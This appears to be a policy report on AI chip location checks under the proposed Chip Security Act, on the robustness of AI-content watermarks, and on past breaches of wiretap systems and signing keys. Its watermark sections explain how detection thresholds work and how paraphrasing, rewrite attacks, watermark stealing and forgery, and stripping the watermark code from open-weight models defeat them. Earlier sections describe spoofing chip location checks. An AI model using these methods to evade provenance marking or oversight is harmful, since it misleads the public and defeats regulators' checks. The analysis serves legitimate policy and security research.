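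A radio or laser link through the air could be faster than fibre, because light travels through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A signal would cover the straight line from Shanghai to Osaka in about 4.5 milliseconds, slightly less than the real connection from Tokyo takes. IAPS doubts that this is practical, because converting the signal between cable and air takes time at both ends. A cautious regulator could guard against it by calculating all distances at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Tokyo chip's limit would then grow to about 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai, so the check would no longer clear the chip. IAPS expects that this rule would often fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps more than half the time.

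The unsigned design is meant to be more precise. Its landmarks time one another to learn how delay usually relates to distance in each region. It cites a study that located computers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks. But this method assumes that the chip has an ordinary connection, so an owner with private fibre could make the chip look closer to a landmark than it is. Using only the physical limit on signal speed is less precise but harder to cheat, and it is precise enough where the nearest forbidden country is far away.

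The chip's private key is a more serious weakness than its connection, because a decoy that holds a stolen key can meet any deadline. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. They correctly re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests, but a regulator might have to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart, which is much harder.

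The landmarks need protection too, because an intruder who controlled them could report false times. IAPS cites research in which manipulating a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. Mistakes can have a similar effect. In a test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), one of 169 computers appeared to answer from a distant location in less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible. Its operator had registered the wrong location, and the researchers' method discarded the reading because it did not fit the others.

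Landmark servers are therefore a concentrated target for attackers, though an intruder could do little more than make smuggled chips pass the check or make honest owners look suspicious. To keep owners' locations private, Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which the chip itself times the landmark's replies and reports only that it is in a permitted area. The regulator would then have to trust the chip's measurement as well as its key.

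### The H100 prototype and other ways of checking

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version of the timing check already works on Nvidia's H100. The prototype is good evidence that existing chips can take part in such a check, but weaker evidence that the check would catch smugglers, because engineers can get a prototype working without anyone trying to cheat it.

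Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a few dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate a higher cost, with under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Spread over a million chips, the landmarks would cost at most $12.50 per chip per year, for processors that sell for tens of thousands of dollars. These estimates leave out the cost of investigators, who would have to follow up slow or missing replies.

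Avellar and Grunewald compare the timing check with five other ways of finding out where chips are:

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Smugglers can forge documents |
| On-site inspections | High | They are expensive, and owners can stage them |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Owners could substitute AI-generated video |
| Live video tours directed by an auditor | Medium | Owners could fake the video or stage the tour |
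| Recalling random chips at short notice | High | Owners could send replicas or swap serial numbers |
| Timing replies to landmark servers | High | It works only once chips are installed and connected |

In a random recall, the owner would have to deliver a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips, which would limit the disruption. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

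In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accuse three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China and showing inspectors dummy servers instead. The dummies allegedly did not work but carried the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A timing check would have exposed the dummies, because they could not have signed a reply. Inspections can in turn find a computer that is answering with a stolen key.

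This is a good reason to combine the methods. Avellar and Grunewald would use timing for routine checks and send inspectors to risky sites or when something looks wrong. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached much the same conclusion in a comparison published in September 2026. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, they judged timing checks and physical inspections to be the two best methods, with timing the more cost-effective, and recommended a timing system backed by a small number of inspections.

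The agreement is some evidence, although Grunewald works for IAPS, which has promoted the timing method since 2024. Both comparisons rely largely on judgements about cost and design. Neither can show how many smuggled chips a full-scale system would catch, because nobody has yet used one against smugglers.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest thing to a large trial. According to TechInformed, citing Reuters, customers install the software, which collects data on their processors' performance and estimates the processors' location partly from how long they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to make the software optional when it first showed it to customers privately, but at the end of November 2026 it announced that it would require it for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI processors) outside the United States. Eastland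 reported that the tool can track locations for US government audits.

Nvidia now requires the neoclouds to accept monitoring as a condition of doing business, so for them the software is no longer the optional feature that David Reber contrasted with a backdoor in August 2025. It is still not exceptional access if it only reports on the machines.

By early December the tool covered more than 100,000 processors. That shows customers will run such software on a large scale, but it is little evidence about smuggling, because the customer has to install the program and someone who has bought a smuggled chip has no reason to. Fleet Intelligence could still provide indirect evidence. If Nvidia sold a company 10,000 processors and only 9,000 ever reported, investigators would have reason to question the company, but they would not know where the other 1,000 had gone.

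Investigators already have trouble locating chips that they know are in China. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 restricted Nvidia B300 processors in the network of state-owned China Telecom but could not say where they physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava found them through another Nvidia program, which data-centre operators use to monitor their equipment and sometimes leave accessible without a password. The discovery also supports the critics' worry about added complexity, since monitoring software can reveal an honest owner's equipment in the same way.

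Nvidia has changed its position on the extent of smuggling. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. After Lava's discovery, the company told Tom's Hardware that diversion was insignificant, at less than 0.5% in recent court cases, and that tens of millions of its processors were in service in approved countries. For 20 million processors, 0.5% would be 100,000, a small share of Nvidia's sales but potentially a large supply for Chinese laboratories.

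The industry has also given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is possible. Nvidia and other members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it could track its chips. Foster has an interest in saying so, but the release of Fleet Intelligence makes his account more credible.

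The trade group's objection is more convincing as a warning about reliability. Nvidia can evidently estimate where a cooperative customer's processors are, but it is still unclear whether Nvidia or a smaller chipmaker could do the same for an owner who leases private fibre or extracts a key.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act has changed a good deal since Senator Cotton introduced it in May 2025. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) proposed on 28 June 2026, would add a detailed later version to the House defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled AI products sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo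 or any other country the Secretary names.

The Act does not insist on timing checks. It allows four kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- regular statements from a US-based company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- timing checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
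- any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

A US-based company that chose the second option would have to show that it kept continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The large American cloud companies could probably meet this condition in their own data centres abroad and so avoid timing checks. The Secretary could also vary the requirements by region and company, so a neocloud in Malaysia might face stricter checks than an American firm in Norway.

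This flexibility partly addresses the claim that tracking is infeasible. The Secretary would first have 210 days to assess the available methods, consult industry and security experts, and report to Congress. The requirements would have to be consistent with that report and use techniques that were feasible when the Act became law. The Act resembles CALEA more than Clipper in that it would require a capability without prescribing one design.

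The original bill required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes. In the June 2026 text, the Secretary's final rule "may include" a duty to tell the Commerce Department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is outside forbidden locations. The rule would have to give owners a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism first, which matters because a network fault and a smuggled chip can produce the same result in a timing check. The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user. This would make missing chips easier to notice, but the record would need protection from spies.

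Nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's performance, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Like the clause in the earlier version, this does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring them. But the Act's main requirement is to verify where chips are, which a kill switch does not do, so the Secretary would have difficulty using that requirement to justify one. A separate provision for later "enhancements" gives the Secretary more discretion.

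The requirements cover only products for data centres and do not apply to any product inside the United States. This spares American owners from monitoring, but a smuggler could buy chips from a domestic seller and take them abroad without having set up a location check. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

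The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the congressional leaders to agree to include it in the final defence bill. Eastland reported the next day that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the Act and two related bills, and expected to release the package within days. Congress had not yet voted on the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. If the President signs the bill before the end of December 2026 and it keeps the June deadlines, the Secretary's report will be due by late July 2027 and the final rule by the end of that year.

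## Tests of how well AI watermarks survive

Rules on marking AI-generated content are further along than the chip controls. The European Union, California and China all had them in force by December 2026. The rules draw on three techniques. A visible label is a caption, icon or spoken notice telling people that the content is artificial, and anyone can crop it out. Signed metadata is a record attached to the file, with a digital signature that exposes any later change to it. The record proves a good deal while it is attached, but a screenshot doesn't include it. An embedded watermark is a set of small changes to the pixels, sound or choice of words, so it can survive copying.

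### What the laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. A separate paragraph of Article 50 requires organisations that use AI systems to visibly label deepfakes and some published text.

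*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by a group of independent experts (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), is a voluntary code whose signatories agree to put both signed metadata and a watermark on image, audio, video and document files. The press-standards body IPTC thinks C2PA, an industry standard, is the only existing technology that meets the code's criteria for metadata. Plain text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. The code exempts very short text but calls for a watermark on anything longer than 200 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

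By 18 November, 103 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the part of the code for providers. The European Commission (2026) tells companies the code is a way to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance". This claim is too strong, because under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, and applies to systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment moved its start date from January to 2 August 2026 (Zafar, 2026, *California's AI Transparency Act Explained*). Providers must offer users a visible label and put a hidden "latent" disclosure in every file their systems create. TechInformed reports that, where feasible and reasonable, this disclosure gives the company, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier.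 The statute, which the law firm Orrick reproduces, requires labels to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where technically feasible.

China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, put more weight on visible labels. Providers must add these where content could mislead the public, and must record in the file's metadata that the content is artificial and which company's service produced it. The rules encourage embedded watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and tell viewers when content is, or may be, AI-generated.

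None of these laws sets a minimum detection rate. The EU code calls for companies to test their marks against paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, cropping, and printing and rescanning, as well as deliberate attacks. But no recognised benchmarks exist yet, so companies use their own. Most of the independent evidence therefore comes from academic research.

### How a text watermark works

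John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described the best-known text watermark in 2023, in "A Watermark for Large Language Models". A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The watermark changes the scores just before the pick:

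1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random-number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens. The favoured share is γ, often a half or a quarter.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every favoured token and then picks as usual.
4. For the next token it repeats the process, which gives a new split.

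A bonus of 2 multiplies a favoured token's odds by about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is favoured, the software picks the favoured one 88% of the time. If only one token makes sense, as in the middle of a name, the bonus changes almost nothing. The watermark is therefore weaker in computer code or a list of facts than in an essay.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the split at each position and counts the favoured tokens. A person writing without the key will use favoured tokens about as often as chance predicts, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

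z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and g is how many of them are favoured. The numerator is the amount by which g exceeds the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation in g.

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, the minimum length for watermarking under the EU code, and γ is 0.5. Unwatermarked text would contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 140, z is 40 / 7.1, or about 5.7, and the probability of a count that high by chance is around one in 100 million. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of 4, which wrongly flags about three in 100,000 unwatermarked passages.

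If someone rewrites the passage and 115 favoured tokens remain, z falls to 2.1 and the detector misses it. Any count below 129 is under the threshold, so removing 12 of the 40 surplus tokens is enough. Replacing one word can also change whether the next token counts as favoured, because the split for that token depends on the word before it.

The detector's operator could lower the threshold to catch the rewritten passage, but would then wrongly flag about 20,000 of every million human-written passages, which a university checking essays could hardly accept. Testing longer passages is a better remedy. If 57.5% of the tokens are still favoured, as in the rewritten passage, z grows with the square root of the length and reaches 4 at about 710 tokens.

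### Results for text and images

A follow-up paper from the Maryland group, also from 2023, reported a similar figure for watermarked text that people had been asked to paraphrase thoroughly. The detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise the watermark at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A text watermark can therefore survive a good deal of good-faith editing in a long report, but probably not in a product review or a social media post.

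Software written to remove watermarks does much better than human editors. "Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks" (Yixin Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly complete success against seven recent methods, for less than a dollar per million tokens. "Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models", also from 2025, reports that models trained to rewrite text to evade one watermark also evaded others not used in their training. Keeping the details of a scheme secret may therefore protect it less than its owner hopes.

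Images have far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph of text does, and the better image watermarks usually survive compression and resizing. Google's researchers reported in October 2025 that its SynthID system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Massin (2026) writes in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that the company has since been working with Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI and others.

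Deliberate attacks on image watermarks often succeed. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a general-purpose attack that requires no access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking scheme. They tried it on seven watermarks, and even the most resistant was detectable in only 43% of the altered images. In a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, a large AI conference, the winning team erased 95.7% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images.

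These are laboratory results, and most people who post an AI-generated picture will not run removal software on it first. But a single skilled person can turn a published attack into an easy-to-use tool. Bontcheva and colleagues found that in most cases no single marking technique meets all of the Act's requirements, and accepted that watermarks in plain text may be less reliable than other marks.

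### The argument that strong watermarks are impossible

In "Watermarks in the Sand" (2023), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if an attacker cannot erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content. They argue that, under two assumptions, no watermark is strong.

The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered text or picture is still a good answer to the original request. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of them must be able to turn one good answer into nearly any other.

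If both hold, an attacker without the secret key can keep changing the answer and discarding any changes that make it worse. Eventually the result is close to a random choice among all the good answers, with little connection to the first one. A usable detector must rarely flag unwatermarked content, so it cannot flag most good answers, and the attacker's final version will probably pass.

The second assumption is more doubtful. If a request has only a few good answers, small changes may not lead from one to another, although such answers leave little room for a watermark anyway. The process can also take many steps, and an attacker with an equally good unwatermarked model would use that instead. Zhang and colleagues reply that judging an answer is easier than writing one, so the attacker can use a weaker model than the one that produced the content. Their assumptions should become easier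 to meet as freely available models improve.

The argument is a strong one against any law whose purpose depends on stopping a determined forger, though a watermark could still survive ordinary editing and careless users.

### Open-weight models and the comparison with Clipper

With an open-weight model, the user chooses the software that turns the model's scores into text. The code that adds the watermark bonus to those scores is separate from the model, so the user can delete it or use a program without it. Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022, came with watermarking code that users could disable by removing one line.

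Developers can train a model to produce the watermark without separate code, but further training on ordinary material tends to weaken it. The EU code encourages developers to build watermarks into models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) do not exempt open-source systems, according to the law firm William Fry. When it comes to later removal of metadata, however, the EU code only requires open-source developers to advise against it in their documentation.

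From 1 January 2027, California will also bar platforms that host AI systems from knowingly offering ones that omit the required disclosures, according to a bill digest published by the news organisation CalMatters. This could keep unmarked systems off the popular download sites, where casual users look first, but it will not affect copies that people already have or alter themselves.

Clipper had much the same difficulty with the LEAF, the block of data that let police recover a call's key. The user owned the device that had to send the LEAF, and Matt Blaze found a way to send a useless one. Watermarks are weaker in one respect, because a Clipper chip would not decrypt a message that arrived without a valid LEAF, whereas no phone or web browser requires a watermark before displaying a picture. A hosted AI model has an advantage over Clipper, because the user never controls the machine that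 adds the watermark and can only try to remove it afterwards.

A watermark failure does less harm than a wiretap failure, because a stolen watermark key does not expose anybody's calls or files. Watermarks are also more useful when compliance is partial. A wiretap system is of little use if the criminals it targets buy other products. But a watermark that most large companies apply can still help a search engine label pictures or a developer keep artificial text out of its next model's training data, even if every professional propagandist avoids it.

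However, partial compliance could make propaganda more convincing when the propagandist removes the mark. If nearly all the AI-generated pictures people see carry a label, they may start to assume that an unlabelled picture is genuine.

### Forged marks and marks that identify people

An attacker may want to add a watermark instead of removing one. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in "Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models" that they could learn a text watermark's pattern by sending a model ordinary requests. For less than $50 they could produce text that the detector accepted as watermarked more than 80% of the time. A forger could use this to make a company's model appear to have written something defamatory. Andreas Müller and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could copy certain kinds of image watermark from a single watermarked image. Someone embarrassed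 by a genuine photograph could add such a watermark to it and cite the detector's result as evidence that the photograph was AI-generated.

Signed metadata is harder to forge as long as the signing key stays secret. The EU code requires companies to protect that key but makes an exception where the system runs on the user's machine and secure handling is not possible. In that case the user may be able to extract the key and sign false records. Protecting the key is also not enough if the device itself can be made to sign false records. In 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates behind its cameras' authenticity records after a photographer got a camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

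Public detectors also help attackers, who can use them to check whether their attacks work. The EU code requires companies to offer a free public detector for content the public may see, but because of this risk it encourages limits on how many requests a user can make. It also allows companies to restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and the police.

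The Maryland watermark shows only that a text is AI-generated. Other designs can carry a number. A 32-bit number, as long as the chip identifier in a LEAF, can distinguish more than four billion accounts. An older example is the pattern of tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to every page. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, decoded one such pattern in 2005 and found the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

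None of the three sets of rules requires the hidden mark to name the user. But a company that kept records of who made each file could use California's unique identifier to find the account behind an anonymous cartoon, and a court might order it to do so. The Act requires the public detection tool to withhold personal provenance data, which protects the cartoonist from strangers more than from the company. The EU code goes further: it discourages private information in metadata and makes logs of a system's output optional. China's rules let a user request a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

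## Compromises of wiretap systems and master keys in use

Intruders have broken into deployed wiretap systems and misused signing keys several times. Published investigations of some of these cases show what the intruders gained and how hard it was to shut them out. None of these cases involves a control on AI chips, because no government yet runs a licensing or shutdown scheme for them.

### Vodafone Greece, 2004 and 2005

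In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders began tapping about 100 phones on Vodafone's Greek network. Their targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the operation from technical documents and testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

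Ericsson, the Swedish company that made Vodafone's switches, supplied lawful interception in two parts. A function inside the switch copied a call and sent the copy to a police line. A separate management program let the phone company's staff enter each warrant. Each part kept its own list of taps, so an auditor could compare the two and find any tap without a warrant.

A software upgrade in early 2003 added the copying function to Vodafone's switches, but the company had not bought the management program. The switches could therefore tap calls, but Vodafone had no normal way to order or audit taps. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that operators had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords that activated the function.

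The intruders activated the switches' call-copying function themselves. Ericsson had designed the switches to accept new code while running, since a restart would cut off calls. The intruders used this feature to alter 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in a switch. Their program, equivalent to about 6,500 lines, made the copying function duplicate the targets' calls and send them to mobile phones the intruders had registered that summer. It stored the tapped numbers in its own part of the memory and kept itself off the list of running programs. An intruder who typed an innocuous command followed by six spaces could turn off the switch's log and then control the taps without leaving a record.

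The intruders gave themselves away by accident when they updated their program on 24 January 2005. The update stopped some text messages from being delivered, the switch generated a failure report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson found the list of tapped numbers in a stored copy of the switch's memory and told Vodafone about the rogue software on 4 March. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive in Greece ordered the software removed, which almost certainly warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones.

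The taps had lasted seven months. Investigators could not establish how the intruders got in, partly because the switches kept their logs for only five days and Vodafone later wiped other access logs during an upgrade. Greece's communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million in December 2006.

Spinellis noted that Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both took the case as evidence that interception interfaces attract abuse. It is good evidence, although the intruders knew the switches so well that they might have been able to copy calls without Ericsson's function. The case also shows how an access feature can spread beyond the countries that request it. Greece's decree on interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, the day Vodafone told the prime minister's office about the taps. Vodafone already had the capability because Ericsson had included it in a general upgrade.

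### What Salt Typhoon reached

Salt Typhoon is a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that broke into American telephone companies. The Wall Street Journal revealed the campaign in the autumn of 2024. Officials have confirmed less than many later accounts claim, which describe the campaign as an attack through the CALEA wiretap systems.

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the intruders had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the intruders had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The FBI (2025) repeated all three findings the following April. The agencies listed the compromised communications separately from the court-order information, and did not claim that the intruders had used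 wiretap equipment to listen to calls.

A senior FBI official said in December 2024 that the intruders had entered the CALEA environment but had not necessarily first got in that way, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the companies, they had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system. CALEA systems also handle court orders for surveillance of foreign agents, so an intruder might learn which of China's spies the United States was watching. The official would not say which foreign-intelligence systems the group had reached, and nobody has publicly confirmed that it obtained this information.

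The scale of the campaign is less certain. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that it affected at least nine American carriers and lasted about two years. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* cites press reports of about 150 high-value targets, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. In December 2024, officials could not say that the intruders had left.

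The group broke in through publicly known flaws in ordinary network equipment, so CALEA does not explain the break-in. Carriers would also have held call records without any wiretap law. But CALEA did put sensitive police information in the carriers' networks, and the intruders copied some of it.

A second breach affected a network the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. The FBI began investigating abnormal activity on the network in February 2026. The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident" in March, according to *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal. The intruders got past the FBI's controls by using the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor. Security Magazine, citing Politico, reported that the system held records of whom suspects had called and personal details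 of people under investigation. In its notice to Congress, the department did not name a culprit or specify what the intruders had taken.

### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, responded to Salt Typhoon by reinterpreting CALEA. Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "effected within its switching premises" has legal authorisation. On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the commission ruled that the section already required carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception, including by foreign spies. It thought carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also proposed rules that would have made carriers and many other communications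 companies write and follow cybersecurity plans.

Three industry associations asked the commission to withdraw the ruling, while EPIC (2025) and staff from Public Knowledge and R Street met with officials to defend it. On 20 November 2025 the commission, by then under Republican control, rescinded the ruling and dropped the proposed rules.

The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives several legal reasons against the ruling. The commission could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, which it had not adopted. CALEA's phrase "within its switching premises" did not cover a carrier's whole network. Interception meant capturing communications as they travelled, but the ruling also covered stored data. The commission added that a vague, uniform duty would do little against a sophisticated state. It also noted that carriers had agreed to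 fix outdated equipment faster, review access controls and share more information about threats.

The commission had a reasonable argument from the wording of the Act, but a duty limited to the switching premises would not cover the route intruders took at two of the carriers. According to the FBI official, they entered through a less protected system and moved across the network to the surveillance equipment, as the January ruling had warned intruders could.

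It is also hard to check whether the voluntary approach is working. The *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) objected that companies had few incentives to fix the weaknesses that Salt Typhoon exploited. In February 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that AT&T and Verizon had refused to release outside reviews of their security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026). In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill for voluntary standards.

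The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026) would create a working group to write standards and a network of independent assessors to certify companies that adopt them. More than a year after the first reports of Salt Typhoon, carriers were still required to provide wiretap access but had no comparable federal duty to secure the networks around it.

### Juniper's altered random-number generator

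In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software that ran its NetScreen firewalls. Companies and governments used these firewalls to encrypt traffic between their offices. Part of the unauthorised code would have let someone who recorded the traffic decrypt it.

The weakness was in Dual EC, a random-number generator that the NSA had helped design and NIST had adopted as a standard. Anyone who can predict the output of a generator used to make encryption keys can recover the keys. Dual EC uses two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s*. At each step, it calculates *sQ* to produce its output and *sP* to produce the next value of *s*.

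Whoever chose the points may know a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. That person can multiply *sQ*, the point behind one output, by *e* to get *e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*, which gives the next secret number and all the generator's later output. An outsider cannot feasibly work out *e* from *P* and *Q*. Two Microsoft cryptographers pointed out this possibility in 2007, but nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept such a number.

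Juniper had used its own *Q* since 2008. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, who analysed successive versions of ScreenOS in 2016, found that someone had replaced it with a different *Q* in 2012. Juniper had said that a second generator would disguise Dual EC's output, but a programming error made the software skip that generator. The intruder therefore had to change little more than one constant to take control of an existing weakness, and the change went unnoticed for about three years.

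This case is weaker evidence about government mandates than the Greek case, because no law required Dual EC and it is still only suspected of being a backdoor. But it shows that an attacker can defeat a lock without stealing its key. An intruder in a chipmaker's development system could add their own public key to the firmware alongside the regulator's, and every chip that installed the next update would accept the intruder's licences too.

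### Three cases of stolen signing power

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, which browsers use to check that a site claiming to be Google, for example, is genuine. Browsers accepted its certificates for any website. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and began issuing false certificates on 10 July. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted at least 531 of them. The intruder probably never copied the signing keys, which were stored in protected hardware, but did control the servers that could use that hardware to sign certificates.

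DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it could find and did not tell the public. It missed one for Google, which someone used to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, until a user there reported a browser warning in late August. DigiNotar cancelled the certificate on 29 August, seven weeks after the first forgery. Because nobody could be sure of having found every false certificate, browser makers issued updates that rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates. The company went bankrupt in September, and the Dutch government had to replace certificates used by its own websites.

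Nvidia lost control of two code-signing certificates and their private keys in February 2022. The certificates identified Windows software as Nvidia's but did not control the firmware inside its processors. The criminal group Lapsus$ leaked the certificates and keys after demanding, among other things, that Nvidia remove the cryptocurrency mining limits from its graphics cards. Within days, researchers found malicious programs carrying Nvidia's signature.

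Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with old certificates so that older equipment would keep working. Cancelling the certificates could have disabled genuine drivers too, so Microsoft relied on rules and lists that blocked particular files. The misuse has no clear end date. AI chips could present the same problem, since a regulator that stopped trusting a stolen key might also cut off honest owners whose chips had not yet received the new one.

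The Microsoft theft of 2023 gave intruders the widest access. Storm-0558, a group that Microsoft linked to China, obtained a key used to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in to a consumer account. A flaw in Microsoft's software made its business email service accept tokens signed with the same key, so the group could forge logins without knowing anyone's password.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that the group had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The misuse began in May 2023 and lasted about six weeks. The State Department discovered it by checking detailed logs that many customers did not have. Microsoft blocked and replaced the key in stages, finishing in early July. It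 had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in 2021. The board found that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained it.

### What a thief could do with each AI key

Chip controls could create several new targets of this kind. Some would be more dangerous than others, and their ranking depends partly on who would be harmed.

| What the intruder controls | Harm to honest owners | Harm to export controls |
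|---|---|---|
| Remote-disable key | Severe: many working chips could stop at once | Small |
| Licence-signing key | Usually small | Severe: smuggled chips could keep running |
| Location server and its records | Moderate: false suspicion and exposed sites | Moderate: smuggled chips could appear to be in permitted places |

The remote-disable key ranks first because its misuse could endanger people uninvolved in smuggling. A shutdown command could cut off a hospital's software or halt a rival laboratory's training run at a critical moment. In the Greek and Microsoft cases, intruders with very broad access used it against a few valuable targets. A government that stole a disable key might likewise stop only one competitor's chips, making it look like an ordinary fault.

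Quickly revoking a stolen key would also help much less if the key could disable chips. Microsoft limited its losses by replacing the stolen key, because the group needed continuing access to read email. A thief with a disable key would need it only for the few minutes it takes to send the commands. The manufacturer might then have to install a new key on machines that were no longer running before their owners could restart the chips.

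A licence-signing key would appeal mainly to smugglers. Its theft might also stay hidden for longer than DigiNotar's forgeries, which came to light because a browser checked a false certificate against stored information about Google's. A smuggled chip with an offline licence would never contact anyone who might notice the forgery. A software mistake like the one in the Microsoft case could also let the key for one class of chip work on others, in which case a theft could undermine controls well beyond the chips the key was meant for.

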